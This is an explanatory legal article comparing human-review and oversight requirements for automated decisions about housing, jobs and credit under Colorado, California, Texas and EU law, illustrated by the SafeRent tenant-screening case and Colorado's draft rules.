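# Human Review of AI Decisions under US State Laws and the EU AI Act

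## What human review laws ask for

Human review laws are statutes and regulations that give a person a role in decisions that an automated system makes, or helps make, about someone else. They cover important decisions about whether someone gets a job, a home, a loan, a college place, insurance, medical treatment or public benefits, and on what terms. Some require a person to take part when the decision is made. Some require a person to reconsider the decision if the one affected objects, and some require a person to monitor the system as it runs, with the power to stop it. All three are called human review, and much of the confusion about the laws comes from treating them as the same thing.

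A rental refusal in Massachusetts in 2021 illustrates the differences. Mary Louis applied for a flat in Malden with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that covers most of her rent. The company managing the building, Metropolitan Management Group, screened applicants with a score from SafeRent Solutions, which rates people between 200 and 800 on their credit history, debts and past evictions. Louis needed at least 443, according to a press account in the AI Incident Database, but scored lower. Bedayn (2024) reports in *Renter scoring firm agrees to pay $2.2 million to settle case* that she appealed with references from two landlords showing 16 years of rent paid early or on time. The managers replied that they did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome" of the screening.

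Louis, another refused applicant and a local housing agency sued, alleging that the score discriminated by race and income. SafeRent's lawyers argued that the company could not be liable because it only scored applicants and left the final decision to the landlord. The landlord attributed the refusal to the score, so neither admitted to making the decision. The judge refused to dismiss the claims on the ground SafeRent raised, and in November 2024 approved a settlement of more than $2.2 million in which SafeRent admitted no fault. The terms that Bedayn reports restrict when SafeRent may show a score for voucher holders and require outside validation of any new score, but they do not give refused applicants a person to appeal to.

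Most of the laws share terms for the parties in a case like this. SafeRent is the *developer*, which builds or supplies the system (the EU's word is "provider"). Metropolitan is the *deployer*, which uses the system to make or influence decisions about people. Refusing someone a lease is a *consequential decision*, meaning one about a person's access to, or terms for, work, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. Each law has its own list. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that California's list of "significant" decisions leaves out insurance and public benefits. Both California and Colorado call the technology *automated decision-making technology*, or ADMT, though they define it differently.

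If the law had required only that a person see Louis's refusal, the staff member who sent the rejection email might have satisfied it. But by the company's own account, that person could not change the result. The plaintiffs' *Amended Complaint* (2022) also alleges that SafeRent gave housing providers only the final score, without the credit and eviction details behind it, so staff had no basis for forming their own view. The case settled before a trial could test these allegations. The complaint also says that housing providers chose the minimum passing score themselves, in consultation with SafeRent, and could set a range of scores for accepting applicants on conditions. If so, "cannot override" described the landlord's policy more than a limit in the software.

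Authority and information would still not have been enough if nobody was inclined to use them. The complaint quotes one property's description of its role as passing on the applicant's details and waiting for a passing score: "We really don't need to know anything else". *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Upturn's *Comments to the FHFA on Tenant Protections*, a submission to the US federal housing finance regulator, cites research and litigation suggesting that housing providers tend to defer to screening reports. A law can fairly easily give a reviewer the power to overrule a score, but it is harder to get the reviewer to consider using it, and the laws differ in how much they do to encourage this.

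### Three jobs for a person

**Involvement in the original decision.** Under some laws, a decision falls outside the rules on automated decisions if a person is sufficiently involved before it is made. California's privacy regulations, for example, cover only technology that "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the test for involvement. The person must understand what the output means and how to use it, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that review. On the facts alleged, Metropolitan's staff would have failed at least the authority requirement, so the California rules would have applied to a landlord in its position if it was large enough for the state's privacy act to cover it.

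Colorado's general privacy statute, which is older than its AI legislation, also has rules that depend on the level of human involvement. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that people may opt out of profiling that feeds certain important decisions. A company must honour the request if the processing is "solely automated" or "human reviewed". It may refuse if the processing meets the stronger standard of "human involved" and it gives the person certain information about the decision.

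**Review on request after a bad outcome.** This review happens after somebody objects to a decision. The main example is Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), under which a person who suffers an *adverse outcome* (a denial, a termination, a reduction or materially worse terms) may ask for "meaningful human review". The act defines this as review by a trained person who can override the decision, looks at the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The deployer must offer it "to the extent commercially reasonable". In California, a business can generally avoid offering an opt-out if it offers a similar review, an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

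Colorado's act covers decisions about residential leases. If the act had governed Louis's application, the company's flat statement that it takes no appeals would have been hard to defend, unless the company could show that a review was not commercially reasonable. A reviewer could also have weighed her landlords' references without knowing anything about SafeRent's formula. But Louis would have had to ask for a review, because the act doesn't send a refusal to a reviewer unless someone disputes it.

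**Continuing oversight of the system.** Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires *human oversight* of a high-risk system as a whole, rather than review of any one applicant's case. People must be able to understand, monitor, override and stop the system while it is in use. The duty applies even if nobody has complained. Someone overseeing a tenant-screening score would look at results across many applicants, and might notice that voucher holders scored poorly even though a public authority was paying most of their rent. The plaintiffs alleged something close to this about SafeRent. The oversight duty alone would not have got Louis an answer about her references.

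### Why one definition does not serve for every job

California and Colorado attach different consequences to inadequate human review, such as an employee glancing at a score and signing. California exempts decisions with human involvement from its ADMT rules. The glance breaks no rule in itself, but it does not qualify for the exemption, so the business must give the applicant notice and either an opt-out or an appeal. Colorado requires deployers to provide meaningful human review, so a deployer that offers only a glance violates the act, which classes violations as deceptive trade practices.

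Colorado's standard for reviewing appeals and California's test for human involvement in a first decision each cause problems when used for the other purpose. If a landlord had to meet Colorado's standard on every application, someone would have to go through the primary evidence in every file, and the score would save very little work. Deployers would either drop the tool or, more likely, press for a looser reading of the standard, which would then also apply to people like Louis on appeal. California's test covers whether the person making the first decision understood the output. It doesn't address the new material that applicants often bring to an appeal, or the fact that the organisation has already made a decision and may want to defend it.

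Review on request is also a poor substitute for oversight, because the reviewer sees a skewed sample. Louis wrote back with references, but many refused applicants look elsewhere, and accepted applicants have no reason to write. A conscientious reviewer could reverse a dozen refusals on their merits and never learn that the formula gave no weight to vouchers. Oversight is an equally poor substitute for review. Suspending a scoring system is a clumsy way to correct one applicant's file, and a person can have the power to suspend it without ever reading that file.

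Oversight would be an even worse test of human involvement. Nearly every organisation can name someone with the authority to switch a system off. If having that authority counted as taking part in each decision, almost no decision would qualify as automated under the law.

The Colorado act uses "human review" in more than one sense. Besides its defined term, the phrase appears in the act's exclusions, which exempt tools that only summarise, organise or present information for a person to review. There it means only that a person reads the material. For decisions in a covered field, a tool loses this exclusion if it produces a score, ranking or recommendation that *materially influences* the decision, meaning that the output is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome. The act applies the same test of material influence even when a person makes the decision. A manager who studies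 a SafeRent score carefully, weighs it against other papers and then refuses the applicant might therefore fall outside the California rules but would probably still be covered by Colorado's.

### The laws and their dates

Most of these laws were passed by US state legislatures or issued by state regulators. When Bedayn wrote about the SafeRent settlement in late 2024, state proposals on AI decision systems had largely failed to win enough support, and people were challenging the systems in court instead. That has since changed, though less than many summaries suggest. The EU's AI Act is the most useful comparison because it discusses human oversight in the most detail. The table omits New York's LOADinG Act of 2024 because that law covers automated decision-making by the state's own agencies and would not apply to a private landlord.

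| Law | Job of the human | Definition of the human's part | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189 | Review on request after an adverse outcome | Yes: "meaningful human review" | Applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2024 AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) | None in force | None in force | Repealed in May 2026; never took effect |
| California, ADMT regulations | Involvement in the original decision; human appeal as an alternative to an opt-out | Yes: "human involvement", in three parts | ADMT duties apply from 1 January 2027 |
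| Texas, TRAIGA | None in general | No | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| EU, AI Act | Continuing oversight of high-risk systems | Lists what overseers must be able to do; does not define review | Applies from 2 December 2027 (stand-alone systems) or 2 August 2028 (systems in products) |

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA) contains no general duty of human review, contrary to much of what has been written about it. For private deployers, the closest provision lets the state's attorney general ask about their oversight process during an investigation.

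Colorado's 2024 act, often cited as the country's first comprehensive AI statute, never applied to anyone. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* (2025) moved its effective date from 1 February 2026 to 30 June 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Delays Comprehensive AI Law With Further Changes Anticipated* (2025) attributes the delay to lawmakers wanting more time for substantive changes. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the new date, and Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) states that the 2024 act will not take effect. Older guides include risk-management programmes and impact assessments that the replacement dropped. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page uses the short title "ADMT Act" for the 2024 bill, while practitioners use it for the 2026 one, so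 the bill number is the safer reference.

The same official page confirms 1 January 2027 as the date for the new Colorado law, and Zweifel-Keegan still gave that date on 20 November 2026. The law's detailed requirements were less settled. The attorney general must adopt rules on consumer notices and human review by the day the law takes effect, but in late October those rules were still an interim draft. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations under them. The interim draft kept the January date. The attorney general's office offered instead to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw reasonably objected that such a statement is not binding.

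A lawsuit may also delay enforcement past the effective date. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 act in federal court, and Davis Wright Tremaine quotes an order that bars the attorney general from enforcing that act or any replacement passed in the 2026 session. The order covers conduct that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. Depending on when that ruling comes, a deployer could breach the Colorado act for a time without facing action over it.

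The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages, and an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, delayed those for high-risk systems. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the amending law's publication date as 24 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 14, on human oversight, is in section 2. The new date for stand-alone systems listed in the Act's Annex III is 2 December 2027, as confirmed by *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. For systems built into products, it is 2 August 2028, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). National market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, received their powers on 2 August 2026,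 sixteen months before the earliest of these oversight duties begins.

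## Deciding whether a decision is covered

A deployer has to work out whether a law covers a decision before it can know what it owes the person affected. Under the EU's privacy law, California's regulations and Colorado's general privacy rules, coverage depends on how much a person contributed to the decision. Under Colorado's 2026 act and the first version of the Texas bill, it depends on how much the software's output contributed.

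### Europe: more than a token gesture

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, predates the AI statutes and has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

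The EU's data protection authorities concluded in their 2018 guidelines on automated decision-making and profiling that an organisation cannot escape the rule by having an employee click "approve" on every output, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it. Human involvement has to be more than "a token gesture". It must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, and that person should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's profiles without influencing the result does not count. The guidelines are not binding law, but they are still the usual starting point for interpreting the article.

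The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave the score and outlined its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. SafeRent's lawyers later made much the same argument in Massachusetts.

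The Court of Justice held that producing the score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The Court of Justice was also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, because the lender could not explain the score and the scoring company would not have to. Under this reasoning, Article 22 still covers the score when a person at the lender signs the refusal. The judgment does not define "strongly". A lender whose staff regularly use other evidence to approve people with low scores would have a good argument that it does not draw strongly on the score.

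### California: three conditions

Under California's test for *human involvement*, as Zweifel-Keegan sets it out, the reviewer must understand the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Training can provide the understanding and a written policy can grant the authority, but the analysis requires work on each file, and the business must give the reviewer something besides the score. None of these conditions depends on the results of the review, so a reviewer who analyses a thousand files and agrees with the software every time could pass. That record would be harder to defend under the European guidelines, where the test is whether the person had any influence.

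A business that cannot show human involvement must normally let people opt out and have the decision made another way, unless it offers a human appeal. The choice between involvement and an appeal depends largely on staff time, since involvement takes work on every application and an appeal only on disputed decisions. For admission, acceptance and hiring decisions, a business need not offer an opt-out or an appeal if it uses the tool solely to assess someone's ability to perform, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The business must still give notice before using the tool.

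The regulations apply only to businesses that meet one of three thresholds in the state's privacy act: having annual revenue of roughly $28 million, processing the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earning more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. They also cover only decisions that provide or deny something. Zweifel-Keegan contrasts these limits with Colorado's act, which has no size threshold, covers nonprofits, and can reach worse prices or terms as well as refusals.

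### Colorado's three grades of automated processing

The rules under Colorado's general privacy act sort automated processing into three categories by how much a person does. *Solely automated* processing has no human review, oversight, involvement or intervention. In *human reviewed* processing, someone looks at the processing but does not engage enough to count as involved. In *human involved* processing, someone meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the outcome.

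The middle grade covers what the European guidelines call a token gesture, and the rules treat it like full automation for opt-out requests. The top grade is easier to reach than California's standard in one respect. It lets the person consider the data *or* the output, so someone who thinks hard about only a score might qualify. California would also require that person to analyse any other relevant information.

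These grades do not help a rejected job applicant. According to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the privacy act's opt-out from profiling does not cover data from the employment context, whereas the 2026 act covers it.

### Colorado's "materially influence" test

Colorado's 2026 act defines automated decision-making technology (ADMT) broadly, as technology that processes personal data and produces output used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. The act's duties apply only if the output materially influences a consequential decision. The definition of material influence has two conditions, and both must be met.

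The first requirement is that the output be a "non-de minimis" factor used in making the decision, meaning one that is not too small to matter. A score that a landlord buys but nobody consults is not a factor. The act separately excludes incidental, trivial and clerical uses.

The second part of the test requires the output to affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying, or otherwise meaningfully altering how" the decision is made. Much of the later argument over the rules comes from this wording, which can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, supported by the words "affects the outcome", a ranking counts only if the result would have been different without it. On a looser reading, supported by "how a consequential decision is made", ranking people is one of the listed ways of affecting an outcome, so it is enough that the ranking changed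 how the manager went about the decision.

The act also excludes tools such as calculators, databases, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning. General-purpose chatbots are excluded only if nobody configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their acceptable-use policy prohibits that use. A manager who pastes application forms into such a chatbot and asks for the best ten would probably lose the exclusion, because the manager then intends the tool for consequential decisions. Routine scheduling, administrative routing and customer service triage are not consequential decisions as long as they do not materially influence someone's access to anything. Fraud prevention is excluded without that condition, which could matter to a person whose application stops at an identity check.

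Some organisations and products have exemptions or substitutes, which differ in how much they remove:

| Who or what | What the act relieves them of | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers subject to Colorado's law on algorithms in insurance | Everything in the practice of insurance; the act deems them compliant | Duties for their own hiring and employment decisions |
| Health-care entities under the federal health privacy law (HIPAA), and their business associates | Nearly all duties; providers must operate from a location in Colorado | Employment decisions; a general notice to patients; disclosures about decisions on financial assistance |
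| Medical devices under federal Food and Drug Administration oversight | Nearly all duties | The act's provisions on liability for discrimination |
| Lenders that send federal credit notices | A second notice, if the federal one has the required content | The applicant's right to ask for human review |
| Schools and colleges under the federal student records law (FERPA) | Separate notice, correction and review processes, if existing ones qualify | A reasonable way to request correction and reconsideration |

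An insurer outside the deemed-compliance rule must still send the act's disclosure after an adverse outcome, where it applies. A hospital that uses software to decide who gets discounted care must explain the software's role and how to request human review "where applicable". The act covers insurance and health care, but many of the main organisations in both fields are largely outside it.

### The draft standards and the presumption

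The act lets the attorney general clarify "materially influence" by rule, including by setting presumptions. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for comment. The standards differ mainly in how small a factor must be to count as de minimis.

**Standard 1** excludes only a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" impact. An output is not de minimis just because other factors mattered more. Fisher Phillips reads the standard as covering a recommendation that merely nudges a decision.

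Standard 2 excludes any factor that is not a "substantial factor". An output may be de minimis if other relevant factors independent of it played a significantly larger role. It also matters whether the decision-maker understood the subject, analysed other information and had the authority to act on it, which is similar to California's test for human involvement.

Suppose an employer gives experience a weight of 40%, a software ranking 35% and a work sample 25%. Under Standard 1, the ranking is clearly covered. Under Standard 2, the answer depends on whether the ranking is compared with each other factor separately or with all of them together. Experience alone does not play a significantly larger role than the ranking, but experience and the work sample together, at 65%, arguably do. The notice refers to "other relevant factors" in the plural but does not specify which comparison to use.

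Both standards included the same presumption. It applied if an output such as a score, rank or recommendation met three conditions:

- it was about the individual concerned;
- the decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or it screened the data that the decision-maker saw;
- it was consistent with the outcome.

The deployer could rebut the presumption, but the two standards suggested different evidence. Standard 1 listed a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output, proof that they never saw the output, a decision that went against it, and a documented cut-off that the deployer applied consistently. Standard 2 suggested an independent review, by someone with the knowledge and authority to act on it, of substantial other information that supported the outcome.

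The October draft kept the presumption and adopted Standard 2. Crenshaw credits the draft with recognising consistently applied hard cut-offs and other contemporaneous evidence as rebuttals, alongside independent review. SIFMA (2026), the securities industry's trade association, had also favoured Standard 2, but wanted the department to go further and recognise that automated "out-sorting" for human review does not materially influence a decision. That is plausible for applications that the software sends to a person who decides them afresh, but much less plausible for those it does not send.

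The attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, although they were not yet final in early December. Under the adopted text, as quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter about recruiting, an output is presumed to influence a decision when it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends a person and the deployer reviews it before or during the decision. The employer can rebut the presumption by pointing to a decision that went against the output, or to an independent review of other substantial information by someone with the expertise, authority and time "reasonably necessary" to do it. Staney does not mention whether the outcome must also agree with the output for the presumption to apply. Standard 1 included that condition and also allowed disagreement as a rebuttal, so the rebuttal in the adopted text does not settle whether the condition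 survived. Under either version, it helps an employer to keep a record of decisions that depart from its software's advice.

### Is agreement evidence of influence?

The US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". Crenshaw argues that it applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the tool's conclusion on independent grounds, so the trigger "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it". The Chamber's earlier *Comment on Colorado ADMT* made the same objection to Standard 1. Choosing Standard 2 did not resolve the objection, because both standards included the same presumption.

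The Chamber is right that agreement between a manager and a tool proves little about whether the tool influenced the decision. If a tool picks 10 of 87 job applicants for interview, a manager who never saw its choices and drew ten names from a hat would still match it, on average, for about 69 of the 87, because both turn most people down. A good manager and a good tool would agree more often than that, and agreement would become more common as the tool improved, even if the tool had no influence.

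The presumption that the output influenced the decision applies only if the two agree and the decision-maker either saw the output or worked from data that the output screened. The deployer then has to produce evidence to rebut it. The deployer has that evidence, because only the employer knows what the manager read and when. If it fails to rebut the presumption, the act's duties apply to the decision, but this does not establish that the decision was wrong or discriminatory.

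The agreement condition also narrows the presumption, which would otherwise extend to cases where the manager saw the score and decided the other way. The Chamber wants to replace the condition with a standard based on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent review. A regulator might then have to show that a reviewer had looked at nothing but the score, which is difficult to do from outside the company. Companies still have a reason to review carefully under the presumption, contrary to what Crenshaw suggests, because a careful review with a record is the main way to rebut it.

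The objection is stronger when it relies on the act's second requirement, that the output "affects the outcome". An employer might admit that a score was a serious factor and still show that the applicant would have been rejected without it. On the strict reading, the act does not cover that decision. Yet the August draft of Standard 2 allowed rebuttal only by evidence that the output was de minimis. The October draft's wider list of evidence may leave room for this argument, and the legislature expressly authorised presumptions, but a court could still find that a rule about the first requirement cannot settle whether the second is met.

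The best evidence on causation is a judgment that the manager records before seeing the output. Standard 1 listed this as a rebuttal, but Standard 2, which the Chamber preferred, did not list it separately. It required an independent review of other information, which a manager can do after seeing the output.

The Chamber also objects to covering tools that apply fixed cut-offs, which it says involve no discretion by the software. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* included an example in which a tool was covered when it found an applicant's income to be above a $75,000 limit for help with closing costs. This gives the objection some support, because a person applying the limit to the same income would have reached the same answer. But the tool might have read the income wrongly,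 and a notice would give the applicant a chance to find out.

### The first Texas bill's "substantial factor"

House Bill 1709, which Representative Giovanni Capriglione filed in December 2024, was the first version of the Texas act. It would have covered AI systems that were a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. To qualify, a factor had to be considered in the decision, be likely to alter the outcome, and weigh more heavily than any other factor. The Colorado department later used the same phrase in Standard 2 without that last requirement.

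The weighting requirement made the Texas test much narrower. The employer that gave experience 40% and the ranking 35% would have been outside the bill, even if someone lost out on the job because of the ranking. An employer could also have taken a tool outside the bill by lowering its weight slightly, or perhaps by buying several scores so that none had the largest weight. Texas dropped this framework and the general duties attached to it from the law it enacted.

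### Worked example: 87 applicants and ten interviews

An employer uses software to rank 87 applicants, and a manager interviews the top ten. The numbers come from Colorado's August draft rules, which assume that the tool is covered and discuss only the notices to the other 77. Under each test, whether the decision is covered depends on what the manager did before choosing the ten. The manager might open only the files at the top of the list, or might read all 87 applications with the ranking also in view and choose the ten on their merits.

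| Test | Manager opens only the top ten files | Manager reads all 87 files |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Covered: no person considered the other 77 | Probably outside, if the manager has real influence on who is chosen |
| California regulations | Covered, though the hiring exception may remove the opt-out | Outside, if the manager understands the ranking and can depart from it |
| Colorado Privacy Act rules | Do not reach job applicants | Do not reach job applicants |
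| Colorado act, Standard 1 | Covered | Presumed covered; notes made before seeing the ranking would be the best rebuttal |
| Colorado act, Standard 2 and October draft | Covered | Presumed covered; evidence of an independent review could rebut this |
| Texas, HB 1709 (not enacted) | Covered | Outside, unless the ranking outweighed every other factor |

The employer has to apply each test at the point where the applicant who is complaining was turned down, which may be before the hire. A manager who spends an hour with each of ten candidates has certainly taken part in deciding whom to hire. But the other 77 applicants were turned down when the manager drew up the interview list, and the ten interviews are no evidence that anyone considered them.

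In the EU, the company that supplied the ranking might also be making automated decisions. The SCHUFA judgment concerned credit scores, but its reasoning would also apply to a recruitment ranking if the employer draws strongly on that ranking. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example of the decisions Article 22 is meant to cover.

Colorado's adopted rules address a similar case. Staney describes an example in which a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their AI scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it. To rebut the presumption for the 77 applicants, the employer would need a record of what the manager saw in their applications, such as a line of reasons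 for each.

Reading 87 applications and noting reasons takes most of the time that the software was supposed to save. Many employers will therefore use the ranking to decide whom to reject and accept that the Colorado act applies. They must then tell each of the 77 rejected applicants what part the tool played. If the tool draws on a consumer report, the draft rules let an employer use the adverse action notice required by federal credit reporting law, as long as the employer adds the required information about the tool and the applicant's rights. Any rejected applicant can then ask for a person to review the decision.

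## Reviewing a decision on request in Colorado

When a rejected applicant asks for a review, someone at the deployer has to open the file and decide whether the rejection should stand. Colorado's 2024 act provided for an appeal to a person but didn't specify what that person had to do. The 2026 act describes the reviewer's work in some detail. The attorney general's rules specify much more, and business groups have objected to that.

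### The 2024 act's appeal

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) regulated "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to offer an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The deployer did not have to offer an appeal that was not in the person's best interest, for instance because the delay might endanger their life.

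The act did not define human review. It excluded software that detects patterns in past decisions, unless the software was meant to influence a completed human assessment "without sufficient human review", but it did not explain what was sufficient. A landlord could probably have satisfied the appeal duty by having an employee look at the same score again and confirm it. Avoiding the duty altogether would have been harder, because having a person look at a refusal is nearly always technically feasible, whatever it costs.

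The 2026 act requires far more of a review, but it lets a deployer decline to provide one when a review would not be commercially reasonable.

### What the reviewer has to do

In Senate Bill 26-189, the Colorado General Assembly defined "meaningful human review" by who carries it out and how. The deployer designates the reviewer, who must have authority to "approve, modify, or override" the decision. Nobody would have qualified at the company that refused Mary Louis a flat, where staff told her they could not override the screening. A deployer therefore has to designate someone who can issue the lease or reopen the job application. The power to modify also allows intermediate results, such as a lease with a larger deposit.

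It is less clear whether the reviewer must be able to act alone. If every reversal needs a regional manager's signature, the reviewer arguably has authority only to recommend. The definition also allows the deployer to choose the person who made the original decision as the reviewer. It does not cover the common case where the flat has gone to someone else by the time the reviewer decides the refusal was wrong.

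The reviewer must also consider "relevant, available primary evidence". The act does not define primary evidence, but the natural meaning is the material behind a score rather than the score itself, such as rent ledgers, payslips, work samples, or references like the two that Louis sent. A credit score bought from an outside bureau is harder to classify, because it is an input to the landlord's screening tool but also the output of another company's model. The word "available" is vague too. It covers papers in the file and papers that the applicant attaches to the request, but the act does not specify whether the reviewer has to call a previous landlord whose phone number is on the application form.

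The act's only training requirement is that the reviewer "is trained to conduct the review". The act does not specify a syllabus, a minimum number of hours or a test. A course on operating the screening software would probably not count, since the training has to be for reviewing decisions, but a short slide presentation on reviews might.

The requirement not to "default to the system output" is the hardest for anyone else to check because it concerns how the reviewer thinks. A reviewer can meet it and still agree with the software, for example by reading an applicant's references, finding that they are forged and upholding the refusal. But a reviewer who starts from the score and looks for a strong reason to depart from it may be defaulting to it, and the act does not specify how much influence the score may have. As with a first decision, it helps to write down a provisional view of the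 evidence before looking at the score.

Finally, the reviewer needs access to enough information to understand the output's intended use, its material limitations, the categories of inputs and the principal factors that produced it. For example, this information could show the reviewer that a tenant score draws on credit history, debts and evictions but does not account for rent payments. The act does not require disclosure of source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

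This part of the definition guarantees the reviewer only limited information. Knowing that the tool used a category of input such as "eviction records" would not reveal that it had picked up an eviction belonging to someone else with the same name. To discover this, the reviewer would have to look at the entries themselves, which the act covers only through its requirement to consider primary evidence. It is also unclear whether the "principal factors" are those that matter to the tool in general or those that mattered to this applicant's score. The act refers to the factors used to generate "the output", which favours the second reading, but a developer may find it much easier to supply a general list.

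### Which version of the rules stands

The Department of Law filed its first draft of the rules on 11 August 2026, which covered review in Rule 7.7. The Colorado Attorney General had promised a revised draft by 23 September, but the interim draft is dated 6 October, 20 days before the public hearing. That draft covered review in Rule 8.7 instead. The current version is the adopted text dated 18 November, which is not yet final.

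Staney reports that under the adopted text, the deployer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist". These points match the August draft. Staney also links to a legal commentary whose title refers to a "commercial reasonableness roadmap" for human review, so the adopted rules evidently still give guidance on when a deployer may decline. The other provisions described here come from the August draft. The department may have softened or dropped some of them, so a deployer should check each one against the November text before building a process around it.

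### What the rules add

The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law addressed the most obvious gap in the statutory definition by requiring that, whenever feasible, the reviewer be someone who did not make the original decision and is not a subordinate of the person who did. A junior employee may have formal authority to overrule a supervisor but has a strong reason not to use it. The words "whenever feasible" matter for small deployers. A landlord with one employee could review decisions made by that employee, but a landlord with no employees would have to hire someone to separate the two jobs.

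The draft also required that upper management not steer the reviewer and that the deployer protect the reviewer from retaliation. A manager who told reviewers to keep reversals below 5% would presumably be steering them. It is less clear whether circulating a monthly chart of each reviewer's reversals, without comment, would count as steering.

Reviewers' knowledge of the subject had to match the nature of the decision and the harm it caused. Someone reviewing a rejected application for a nursing job, for example, would have to understand the applicant's qualifications. The training had to cover accuracy and objectivity, the information the tool considers, and enough of the subject for the reviewer to recognise when more evidence would help. These requirements went considerably further than the act's bare requirement of training but set no minimum length.

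The ban on help from ADMT is the provision most likely to change how deployers work, because many would otherwise have a language model draft the answer to the request. Staney describes the adopted text as excluding "AI", whereas the August wording was that "ADMT may not assist" in the review. The difference could matter because the act doesn't count databases as ADMT, so the August wording would have let a reviewer look up a file in one. The act also excludes summarising tools from ADMT, but only for "human review of administrative processing". A review of a refusal probably doesn't count as that, so the August wording may have barred an AI summary of a 60-page file. A summary can also influence a reviewer by what it omits, so a cautious deployer would have the reviewer read the file.

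#### Choosing the type of review

Under the August draft, the reviewer began by reading the request, considering the person's circumstances and deciding which type of review could change the outcome.

If the tool seemed to have malfunctioned, such as through a transcription error or a wrong setting, the review could consist of correcting the error and running the tool again. If the tool had worked but should not have been relied on, because it lacked important information or the case was unusual, the reviewer would probably have to look at further evidence from the applicant and consider whether it changed the result. Running the tool again involves ADMT, so the bar on assistance can only have covered help with the reviewer's own judgement.

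Correcting wrong data was a separate route to reconsideration. The deployer had to repeat the decision-making process with the right data and send the applicant the result. The draft did not require a person to do this, so the same software could produce the new decision. That may be enough for an applicant with someone else's eviction on file. However, an applicant whose data are accurate but incomplete needs a human reviewer. The draft reflected this need for applications refused as incomplete, because the deployer had to accept the missing papers only once the applicant asked for human review.

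The reviewer's answer had to state the decision, the type of review, the factors considered and the reasons. The reasons had to be specific to the evidence, and a description of the tool's general logic was not enough. This requirement is useful because a reviewer who has not opened the references will struggle to write anything specific about them.

#### Suspending the outcome

The draft also required a deployer to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". A bank can easily postpone closing an account, and a landlord can let a tenant stay while someone reconsiders a decision not to renew the lease. To suspend the refusal of a new tenant, however, the landlord would have to let them move in or hold the flat for them. Holding a flat that rents for $1,800 a month for 45 days would cost about $2,700 in lost rent. This is literally possible, but a landlord would argue that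 "where possible" was not meant to cover it, and the draft included no example to settle the point.

### The developer's instructions

A reviewer cannot learn a tool's limitations or principal factors unless its developer discloses them. From 1 January 2027, the act requires developers to tell each deployer the tool's known limitations and to provide instructions for use, monitoring and "meaningful human review, where applicable". A developer that supplied only a final score, as SafeRent allegedly did, would not meet this duty.

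Under the August draft, the instructions should explain how to analyse an output that influenced a particular decision and, as appropriate, how to find the reasoning and main factors behind it. This supports reading "principal factors" as the ones that mattered to the person concerned. A developer could withhold trade secrets, but it had to cite its legal authority and still provide enough information to satisfy the act in some other way. Many screening products run on another company's language model. The draft required the maker of such a product to obtain the model developer's documentation and pass it on if its customers configured the product further.

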